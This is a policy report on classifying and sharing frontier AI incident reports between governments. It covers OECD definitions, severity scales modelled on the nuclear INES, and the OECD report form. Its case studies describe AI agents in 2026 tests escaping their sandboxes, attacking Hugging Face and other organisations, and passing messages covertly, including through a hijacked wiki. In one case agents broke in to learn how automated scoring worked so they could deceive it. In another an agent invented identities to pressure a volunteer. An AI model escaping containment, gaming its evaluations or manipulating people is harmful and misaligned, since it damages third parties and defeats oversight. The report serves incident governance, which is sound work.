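# A common classification and sharing channel for frontier AI incidents

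## What an AI incident report is and why governments want to share them

An AI incident report describes something that went wrong, or nearly did, with an AI system. The developer usually writes it and sends it to a public body that oversees AI, though users, victims and outside researchers can write one too. A report can cover any AI system, such as a hiring tool, but the reports governments have argued about since the summer of 2026 concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

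The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to an incident, or still could. The OECD counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) instead uses "incident" for both harmful events and near misses, and found no consensus on the term as of July 2025. It also lists uses for incident reports: fixing the system at fault, spotting new kinds of risk, finding out whether a safeguard works, and estimating risks for insurance.

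### Classification, form and channel

Governments that want to share these reports have to agree on a classification (the categories and severity grades for incidents), a report form (the facts a report must or may contain) and a sharing channel (the route reports take, with its rules on access and secrecy). Each is of little use without the others. If one authority files a breach under "cyberattack" and another files a similar one under "loss of control", anyone searching by just one category will miss the other breach. If the form has no field for the model's name, a government that receives the report cannot tell whether its own hospitals use the same model. Even a complete, well-classified report does not help other countries if governments have no channel for sharing it.

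In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a single standard classification for AI incidents, to be used for mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public. At a virtual meeting of leaders on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), Wong wanted interested countries to first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely.

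A developer that notices one of its models has done damage would report it to a national authority, the public body that receives incident reports in its jurisdiction (the AI Office in the EU, the Office of Emergency Services in California). The authority would check the report, ask the developer questions and apply a notification threshold, which is a test of whether other governments need to know. If they do, the authority would send the report through the channel to those governments, which could warn their own agencies and companies. Information about the incident would then go to other developers, who could check their own systems for the same fault. Laws in a few places cover reporting from developers to authorities, but there is no agreed route for sharing reports between governments. The EU's regime also does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, according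 to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI governance.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title, which people often confuse. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the brief, information sharing is the continuous exchange of findings among developers, researchers and governments, before any incident has happened. They share less when they fear that a regulator or a competitor will use what they disclose. Incident reporting begins with a specific event that meets set criteria, and it usually runs one way, from company to authority, because a law requires it. Incident response is the work of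 containing the damage and recovering from it, under time pressure. The Forum adds that an authority able to receive reports may not have the capacity to act on them.

A channel between governments combines features of incident reporting and information sharing. It carries incident reports, which companies are often required to file, but the reports move in many directions among governments and the exchange depends on trust, as information sharing does. The Forum's warning that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing arrangement exposes them to new reporting duties therefore applies directly to this channel. The Forum has had its own voluntary sharing agreement since March 2025, covering vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and was still exploring how to share with governments when it published the brief.

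### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 shows most of the difficulties. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which are programs that take long series of actions on their own to complete a task, and with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026.

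- Late May: a team inside OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised route, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 5 July: OpenAI opened a security incident after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service. The people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed after repairs.
- 11 to 13 July: the agents carried out the main intrusion into Hugging Face.
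- 16 July: Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, told the public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, said that the company had informed law enforcement, and admitted that it did not know which model was behind it.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had touched OpenAI's data. This detail is in Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.
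- 19 July: an internal alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity.
- 20 July: OpenAI's investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI publicly took responsibility.

The victim, the police and newspaper readers therefore all knew of the attack before the developer knew that its own agent was responsible. Accounts differ on the details. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, relaying interviews by Reuters, reports that OpenAI recognised its agent after the post of 16 July and that the two companies first spoke on 20 July. OpenAI replied that the Reuters reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not name them. The accounts differ by a few days, which would affect a legal deadline that runs from the moment a developer becomes aware of an incident.

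Authorities received information piecemeal, through contacts between individual companies and governments. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, according to a European Commission official on 31 July, OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before going public. California officials later said that the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

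OpenAI (2026) had called its findings of 21 July preliminary, and on 28 July it added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. The same day, the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud company, confirmed that the agents had hacked a customer's assets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Hugging Face published its technical report on 29 July, which was 23 pages long according to Fortune (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published its full 37-page report. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had asked to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, published a separate 91-page analysis the same day. They identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another, about 700 of which joined the attack, as Forlini reports.

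The explanation also changed over those five weeks. In July OpenAI described agents trying to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers within hours, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could deceive it. The first explanation calls for better protection of the answers, while the second calls for training and monitoring aimed at agents that conceal how they reached a result. A reporting system that treated the first report as final would have recorded the wrong cause. The Frontier Model Forum had argued in May that deadlines which assume a finished root-cause analysis produce premature and unreliable reports.

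### What other developers found

After reading OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. It told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had run the test machines with a contractor, Irregular. Neither company knew that the machines had internet access, and the models had been told they had none. Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, though one model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real.

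On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, noticed odd data transfers in its own tests and shut down the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents had not escaped, and its investigation found no resulting harm. In the OECD's terms, this was a near miss. Before publishing the report, AISI told GitHub, where most of the activity took place. AISI said it published the report so that others could learn from the incident.

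Irregular was also involved in incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google. In early August, OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which its agents had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration by Irregular (Carrier Management, 2026). A day later, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. A news site had reported the story first, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In September, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies during testing. The break-ins happened in May during an evaluation by Irregular, and Google kept them quiet for months, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*.

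Another case from September had no obvious victim. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and written some 18,000 posts there to pass messages. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and sent the European Commission an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the EU's rules set no clear deadline for reporting misbehaviour without a concrete consequence.

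### The case for a common minimum

These events are the main argument for making common reporting part of a minimum international duty. Every frontier developer, wherever it is based, would have to report certain events on an agreed form, and national authorities would pass on the serious ones.

The best evidence for it is that four developers had trouble in tests involving the same contractor. Google's incident came in May. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor with a machine-written summary, dates Anthropic's incidents from April to July. A warning about Gemini in late May or June might have led Anthropic to check its test machines before its last incident. How likely that is depends on when Google understood what had happened, which is not public. The effect of OpenAI's voluntary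 disclosure is clearer. Within two days of OpenAI's post, Anthropic had started its review and halted all its cyber evaluations, and a day later it had found all three of its incidents.

Governments also depend on developers for most of what they know, as Wong said in October. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an OECD blog post of 4 December 2026 by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, describes how this dependence leaves policymakers to choose between acting on limited information and waiting too long. The Hugging Face breach shows how far the dependence goes. The company analysed a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions within hours but still could not identify the model.

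A single model can also affect people in many countries. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for one of Anthropic's three incidents and 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued in Britain. Both sets of tests ran with ordinary safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how the model behaves in everyday use. But a tendency that appears in one country's tests is present wherever people run the same model, and the authority that sees it first may be in a different country from the people it affects next.

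The remaining argument is that if reporting duties differ between jurisdictions, a developer can run its riskiest tests where the law requires the least. This is an inference from incentives, and no developer in the summer's events moved its tests to avoid a report. Those events do show that the same breach can be a matter for EU regulators but fall below California's reporting threshold.

### Objections

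Companies already answer to many regulators. In September OpenAI said that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour and that it was working with dozens of agencies around the world, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters. Another report would take time from the people trying to contain the breach. A common form could reduce their work by letting them send one text to many recipients, but only if authorities accept it in place of their own forms. Otherwise it would add to the work.

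A second worry is that nobody will read the reports. The Frontier Model Forum expects broad definitions to obscure useful signals, and Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. But most of what a company investigates would never reach a regulator. Anthropic's 141,006 runs yielded three incidents, and most of AISI's 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, would also give the receiving governments money and staff to analyse the reports.

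Near misses are harder to place, and the developers' body and its critics disagree about them. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, while GovAI would make reporting them mandatory. The summer's incidents support GovAI's position, at least for the graver near misses. AISI called its case the first in which it had seen risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world, yet a duty triggered only by harm would not have covered that case or the German wiki one. Making every anomaly reportable would bring back the volume problem, so the duty would need a severity threshold for near misses as well as for harm.

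The strongest objection to disclosure is that it punishes companies for being candid. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week it published its full report, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and other states' attorneys general had also made requests. Hugging Face had not known whose agents were involved, so OpenAI might have avoided this scrutiny for some time by staying silent. Google said nothing for months and faced no comparable questions until September. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) finds that New York's new law on frontier models also gives some actors a reason not to report.

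A reporting duty on everyone changes part of that calculation, because silence becomes an offence and is no longer to a company's advantage. But it does not remove the fear of the consequences of reporting. GovAI therefore wants governments to pilot safe harbours, which are rules that protect those who report early and candidly from some penalties or liability. IAPS would combine this protection with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission has taken a small step in this direction by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. However, the Commission can also fine the company that files the report.

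Requiring developers to report incidents does not help when they have not noticed them. Hugging Face caught the July intrusion before OpenAI did, and outsiders found the wiki. Matias and Zhang point out that with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the original developer may never see the incident. A common reporting form would have to be open to victims and researchers too, so that an authority could match a victim's account of an attack with a developer's account of an agent that had gone missing. In July, the two accounts were not connected until the 20th, four days after Hugging Face had published its own.

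## Defining an incident and grading its severity

The OECD's definitions are the closest thing governments have to a shared vocabulary for AI incidents. Work on them began in informal workshops in 2022. In January 2023 the OECD set up an expert group to develop a common reporting framework and a public monitor of incidents. The group's four chairs came from the European Commission, the White House, the US standards institute NIST and a Slovenian research institute.

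The OECD first compared how more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, many from outside AI, define an incident. It published the results in 2023 as *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*. Some product-safety standards grade injuries, banking rules deal with financial losses, and environmental standards separate minor damage from major. But most of the definitions distinguish harm that has happened from harm that only might. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) based the OECD's terms on that distinction. An OECD committee approved the paper on 14 March 2024, a day after the European Parliament adopted the EU's AI Act, and the paper's definition of a serious incident closely follows the Act's.

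### Five grades and four kinds of harm

The paper has two grades for harm that could happen and three for harm that has happened:

- An AI hazard could plausibly lead to an AI incident.
- A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster.
- An AI incident leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm.
- A serious AI incident causes a death, or serious harm of one of the four kinds.
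- An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope on its own.

The four kinds are harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, and rights include labour rights and copyright. Harm to property includes a company's financial losses, damage to its reputation and violations of its industrial property, such as patents. The harm can also come from developing a system before its release, or from misusing it.

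The five grades cannot be ranked in a single order of severity. An agent that comes close to shutting down a power grid is a serious hazard, while a chatbot that costs one customer a refund is an incident, though few people would consider the lost refund more serious. An authority that reviewed only cases graded "incident or above" would therefore miss the power grid case.

"Serious" is also a loose term. A death always qualifies, but the rest of the definition is mostly circular, since it describes a serious incident as one that does serious harm. Disruption to critical infrastructure has to be serious and irreversible, so a two-day blackout might not count if the power came back and nobody was hurt. Perset and Aranda leave the judgement to each jurisdiction because it depends on context. That flexibility made the definitions easier for governments to accept, but two authorities can follow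 the OECD faithfully and still grade the same event differently, so when they share a grade across borders they also need to share the facts behind it.

The definitions cover a "series of events" because small incidents can add up to a serious one. If a chatbot gave slightly wrong medical advice to thousands of people, no single case might be serious, but the whole could be. To notice this, an authority would have to connect reports that arrive separately, perhaps from several countries, which is a good argument for a sharing channel. The authority would also have to decide what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists as open questions when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm spread over many deployments of one model.

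One authority could record everything that OpenAI's agents did between May and July as a single incident, while another could record half a dozen. Their totals would then not be comparable.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask where a near miss ends and an incident begins, and whether events without harm should count as incidents. The OECD kept its 2024 definition of an incident in its reporting framework, which has 29 criteria (OECD, 2025). The AI Incident Database, a public collection started by volunteers, counts near-harm events as incidents. For a channel between governments, the scope of reporting matters more than the word, so the channel can keep the OECD's terms as long as it accepts reports of serious hazards as well as incidents.

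### Sorting by harm, cause or type of event

Authorities also need categories so that they can find similar incidents. They can sort incidents by harm, cause or type of event.

The OECD sorts incidents by harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) does the same, using a framework built for CSET after its staff had annotated about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a privacy violation. The annotators agreed most readily about deaths and much less about intangible harm. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball, and people could reasonably disagree about whether anyone was harmed. Figures on tangible harm are therefore safer to compare between countries.

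Hoffmann and Frase also divide potential harm more finely than the OECD. Suppose a self-driving car fails to recognise a red light. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same fault could injure someone another day. The OECD would class both the near miss and the harm issue as hazards. A channel limited to the more serious hazards could use CSET's distinction to separate cases where luck prevented harm from faults that someone found in time.

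Sorting incidents by harm makes them comparable across very different technologies and helps an authority decide which other agencies to involve. It is less helpful for prevention. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* argues that effective prevention requires a better understanding of how AI use leads to harm in practice. Two identical data leaks may need different fixes if a misconfigured server caused one and an agent searching for a way out of its environment caused the other.

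Two taxonomies in use classify by cause. Goals, Methods and Failures, made for the AI Incident Database, records what the AI system was for (face recognition, for example), which technology it used and what went wrong technically. The causal taxonomy of MIT's AI Risk Repository records who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when it happened. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit et al., 2026) reports that the MIT researchers drew on 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They also made a domain taxonomy, which sorts by consequences.

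Classifying incidents by cause is difficult because nobody knows the cause at first. The accepted explanation of the Hugging Face breach changed within five weeks. Goals, Methods and Failures sensibly marks each label as "known" or "potential". MIT's question about intent is harder to answer for agents. OpenAI calls its models' actions unintended, and the company did not intend them, but METR and Redwood concluded that the agents had broken in for a purpose, so two careful officials could answer MIT's question in opposite ways.

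Categories based on the type of event, such as "theft of model weights" or "loss of control", avoid both problems. They suit a first alert because a developer can recognise the type within hours, before it has measured the harm or found the cause. But they go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

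Governments can use more than one of these systems. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions cause friction because legal duties depend on them, while several taxonomies can coexist because they are used to answer different questions. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection, which suggests that classifying every incident takes a lot of work. A channel could collect the type of event in the first report, the harm once the victims have assessed it, and the cause at the end of the investigation.

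### Grading three cases

The Hugging Face breach is an AI incident under the OECD's definition. It falls within the scope because testing a model is part of developing it, and it harmed property. The agents reached internal datasets and stole credentials, and the company had to pay for the clean-up. On this evidence, the harm was not serious enough to grade the breach above "incident", the lowest of the three grades for actual harm. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the same about its wider software supply chain. The company later ruled out bulk extraction from its databases, as far as its logs showed. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly warns that a log with no sign of mass copying does not prove that no data left, but nobody was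 injured, the company could replace the credentials, and there is no known serious violation of anyone's rights.

That is an odd result for an event that Fortune called the first significant autonomous AI hack. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" to the world (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*). An authority could also grade the breach as a serious hazard, because agents with that kind of access might have altered models that thousands of developers download. But the OECD's paper has no rule for an event that did little harm and could have done a great deal, so an official who uses the first grade that fits will classify the breach as an "incident".

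For the second case, suppose a person takes their own life after months of conversations with a chatbot. The death alone makes the incident serious, provided that the chatbot led to it "directly or indirectly". That may be hard to establish, because the person may have been ill for years and the transcripts may contain both encouragement and advice to seek help. Hoffmann and Frase's stricter test requires that the harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. Under the OECD's wording, a contributing role might be enough. The grade could therefore change from "serious incident" to no incident at all as the evidence comes in, and two countries could permanently disagree about it.

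The third case is the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its refusals. Suppose a developer discovers that someone copied the weights a month ago, and nobody has seen the copy in use.

This theft may not count as an AI incident. The OECD's definition requires harm that results from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, but here a person stole the file containing the system. If an authority takes a broad view of "development", the theft could count as harm to property, which includes violations of industrial property, and the enormous cost of training might make the harm serious. If it takes a narrow view, the theft is a hazard, and a serious one if the model could help someone attack a hospital or a power grid.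 CSET's framework lists theft of intellectual property as an intangible harm, but it also requires a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system. A theft by humans has no such link, so the framework would exclude it.

Under the OECD's definitions, the chatbot death outranks the other two cases. That ranking is right for the person's family and for consumer protection, but it puts the least urgent case first for a government deciding what to tell other governments about frontier models. A single death calls for an investigation of one product. Stolen weights could be in use in any country within a day, and an agent that has escaped from one company's test can break into companies elsewhere, but a scale based on harm registers such events only after they have caused damage.

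A finer scale of harm would not solve this. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* already rates 13 categories of harm on five levels, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". A language model assigns the ratings, and MIT reports that its ratings agree with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. This suggests that harm can be graded fairly consistently with little human effort. But "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so a theft of model weights would be rated "Negligible" in most categories.

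### A list of reportable events

One remedy is to list events that count as incidents regardless of how much harm they cause. Sidhu and colleagues quote California's list of critical safety incidents, which covers theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's deception of its developer.

The list's conditions exclude these cases, even though its event types appear to cover them. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Deception counts without injury, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. The theft of weights would not qualify until someone used them to hurt people. The chatbot death probably would not qualify either, since a conversation that goes badly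 wrong is hardly a loss of control. The drafters required harm for most event types, which brings back the problem that listing event types could have solved.

A list without those conditions would work better. It would classify the breach as a loss of control and the theft as a theft, and leave the chatbot death to the harm scale, which handles it well. It is also the easiest remedy to agree on, because governments need to agree on only a handful of names.

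A list of incident types does not rank incidents by severity. "Loss of control" would cover the attack on Hugging Face, the two months of posts on a disused German wiki, and an agent that opened one forbidden web page before a filter stopped it. Without a measure of severity, either every government receives a report about the forbidden web page or officials decide case by case what to leave out. A list also misses any type of incident that nobody foresaw when it was written. It therefore needs an entry for other events of similar severity, which also requires a way to judge severity.

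### Counting the safeguards that failed

Since 1990, the nuclear industry has graded the severity of events, including those that cause no harm. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency drew up the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) that year to give the public in every country a common way to understand an event's severity, as people have for earthquakes. IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) sets out the levels and the grading method.

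Level 0 is for events without safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are an anomaly, an incident and a serious incident. Levels 4 to 7 are an accident with local consequences, an accident with wider consequences, a serious accident and a major accident. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated Level 7, Three Mile Island Level 5, and a single death from radiation Level 4.

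Officials rate each event on up to three criteria and keep the highest rating. They consider the effect on people and the environment, damage to the barriers that hold radioactive material inside a large facility, and "defence in depth", the series of safeguards that stand between a fault and an accident. According to the IAEA, the scale includes safeguards because most events hurt nobody, and rating only actual consequences would put all of those events at Level 0 and make the scale of little use.

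To rate safeguards, officials first work out the worst that could have happened at that kind of facility if every safeguard had failed. Then they count the independent safeguards that were still working. For fuel plants, research reactors and power reactors that are shut down, the manual combines the two like this:

| Safeguards still working | Worst outcome at Levels 5–7 | Worst outcome at Levels 3–4 | Worst outcome at Levels 1–2 |
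|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Officials may add one level if a single fault disabled several safeguards, the procedures were inadequate, or the event revealed a poor safety culture. An event that did no harm and damaged no major barrier cannot go above Level 3.

Operating power reactors have their own tables, based on the same principle. One of the manual's worked examples is a fire in a turbine building that cut off all power at a nuclear plant. The operators kept the reactor cool with diesel fire pumps, and no radiation escaped. The manual still rates the fire Level 3, because any of several further failures could have caused an accident.

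Two other features of INES would be useful for AI. First, a quick response does not lower the grade. In another example, police evacuate everyone near a damaged plant so quickly that nobody receives a significant dose, but the event stays at Level 4 because ratings at that level depend on how much radioactive material was released. By the same logic, Hugging Face's success in stopping the intrusion would not lower the grade of OpenAI's failure. Second, ratings can be provisional. The theft of a radiography device containing a dangerous radioactive source was rated Level 2, then Level 1 after someone found the device undamaged in a ditch the next day.

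### Applying the nuclear method to AI

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's test environment failed, some of its other safeguards were off and its alert came too late. Only Hugging Face's own defences still worked, which counts as one working safeguard, or none if the victim's defences are excluded. Either count puts the breach in the bottom row. The grade is 3 if the worst possible outcome was tampered models spreading through the software of thousands of companies, or 2 if one thinks someone would have caught the tampering early.

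Stolen weights can be run without any of the safeguards on the developer's servers, so the grade would depend on what the model can do, from 1 for a model with modest abilities to 3 for one that can carry out cyberattacks alone. INES grades stolen radioactive sources the same way, from Level 1 to Level 3 depending on how dangerous the source is. Recovering a radioactive source ends the danger, but stolen weights are worse because other copies may remain after the police seize a thief's laptop. An authority should therefore almost never lower the grade.

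For the chatbot death, the worst outcome of a single conversation is the user's death, which is Level 4 on INES, so the failed safeguards alone would rate at most Level 2.

| Case | OECD grade | California's list | Grade for failed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Incident | Not covered | 2 or 3 |
| Death linked to a chatbot | Serious incident, if the chatbot contributed | Probably not covered | Up to 2 |
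| Stolen weights, no known misuse | Hazard to serious incident, depending on the reading | Not covered | 1 to 3, by capability |

The safeguard grades reverse the order that harm alone produced. But if governments copied INES fully and kept only the higher of the two grades, the death would rank highest again, at Level 4 against a maximum of 3. A single number that puts real deaths at the top makes sense for INES, which exists to inform the public. Officials who receive a report through the channel, however, should get both grades, one for the harm done and one for the safeguards that failed, because each calls for a different response.

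The nuclear method does not transfer easily to frontier AI. A plant's stock of radioactive material limits the worst that can happen there, and physicists can calculate that limit. There is no agreed way to calculate the worst a frontier model could do. Developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities could replace the calculation, but then the company that had the incident would supply half of the basis for its own grade. In the nuclear system, state-appointed officers post the ratings, and national AI authorities should post them for AI incidents.

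Counting safeguards is also harder for AI. Under INES, a safeguard is expected to fail about once in every hundred times it is needed, and no developer has published comparable figures for a sandbox or a monitoring system. The safeguards also have to be independent, and those around AI models often are not. At Anthropic, one misunderstanding with a contractor about internet access undid the isolation of all the test machines involved. INES adds a level when failures have a common cause, and this rule would have applied to several developers last summer. The rule does not account for a capable agent, which can search for the weak point in each safeguard in turn. The IAEA says that the scale is not meant for security events or deliberate acts to expose people to radiation, but much of what goes wrong with frontier models looks more like an attack than an equipment failure.

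A second scale is still possible, but all this is a reason to keep it crude. Four levels would be enough at first, with broad bands for a model's capabilities and a simple count of the safeguards that held. INES covered only nuclear plants at first. It was refined in 1992, given an updated manual in 2001 and expanded with dozens of worked examples in the 2008 edition, because officials kept meeting cases that the rules did not settle. More than 60 countries were taking part by 2008, and the European Nuclear Society now puts the number with appointed officers at almost 80.

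Governments could adopt the OECD's harm grades and a short list of event types within months, since both exist in draft or in law. The safeguard scale would need a trial, in which several authorities could grade the incidents of summer 2026 separately and compare results. Their disagreements would show where the rules need work.

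## Writing the common report form

Governments already have a starting point for the report form in the OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out 29 criteria, or facts that a report on an AI incident or hazard can contain. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the OECD, approved the paper in December 2024. The partnership had grown to 46 countries by February 2026 (Digital Watch, *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, 2026), so a form that follows the paper would start with some political support. But approving the paper did not commit any government to using the form, and the OECD meant it to complement national forms rather than replace them.

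### How the OECD chose the criteria

The OECD drew on four sources, which together contained 88 criteria. Two of them, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own AI Incidents Monitor, collect cases in which AI systems caused harm or might have. The third, the OECD's portal on product recalls, holds public notices from 47 jurisdictions. The fourth is a framework for classifying AI systems, whether or not anything has gone wrong with them.

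Ten of these appeared in at least three of the four sources, and the OECD kept them all as "recurrent" criteria. It then added 19 "complementary" criteria for important details that the first ten left out. It sorted everything into eight groups, which it calls dimensions:

| Dimension | Candidates | Chosen | What the chosen criteria cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title, description, link to the AI system, submitter, date, country, supporting material, system, developer or deployer |
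| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity, type of harm, amount of harm, wrongful or unintended use |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Who was affected, human rights, which OECD AI principles were at stake |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Role of the training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Role of the model, usage rights, interaction between AI systems |
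| Task and output | 5 | 2 | The system's task and its level of autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Actions taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else |

Technical criteria were cut the most. The form includes only four of the 25 candidates on data and models, compared with nine of the 14 on basic facts such as the title and date. That is reasonable for a form that anyone should be able to fill in, since a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool cannot know what data its developer trained it on.

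The choice of sources matters more for frontier models. All four sources cover products in use or events that have become public. None collects confidential reports from developers to regulators, so comparing them was unlikely to identify the questions that only a developer can answer, such as which safeguard failed on an unreleased model.

Most of the answers are quick to give. Ten criteria are lists where the submitter can tick several options, two are lists that allow only one choice, and six are checkboxes with room for a short explanation. One is a date and six are open text. The remaining four combine open text with a list or with links and uploaded files. The fixed lists make reports easier to compare and would also help a channel that works in several languages, because officials would have less text to translate.

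### What a submitter must answer

Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

For the third, the OECD offers six kinds of link. The system can directly cause the incident, contribute to it, or fail to act when it should have. The incident can also result from overreliance or deliberate misuse, from human error, or from a system that works as intended but breaks the law. Submitters tick all that apply.

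Officials can also tick more than one severity grade, which partly solves the problem of grading the Hugging Face breach. They can mark it as both an "incident" and a "serious hazard", and other governments will know from the second grade to look more closely.

The date, the country, and the names of the AI system and its developer are all optional, even though country is one of the ten recurrent criteria. Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory part short to make reporting easier, and many victims could not name the system or the developer anyway.

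However, a government needs those four facts to match reports. Suppose a hospital reports that an unknown AI agent broke into its records, and a developer in another country reports that one of its agents got out of a test. If both fill in only the mandatory fields, an official has to pick two free-text descriptions, possibly in different languages, out of hundreds and compare them. With the dates and countries, the official could start by searching for break-ins during the days when the agent was loose. Governments also need the model's name to check their own systems.

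The simplest remedy is to make all four mandatory and accept "unknown" as an answer. A victim could still file a complete report, and other authorities could search for unknown answers that their own reports might supply. The OECD's paper expressly allows anyone who builds a reporting system to make more criteria mandatory, so it would not need to be revised.

The country field also needs a guidance note. In an online attack, the developer, the servers and the victim's customers can each be in a different country. The OECD's wording, "where incident occurred", could refer to any of the three. Submitters should tick them all, because each government has its own reason to know.

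### The European template and CSET's list

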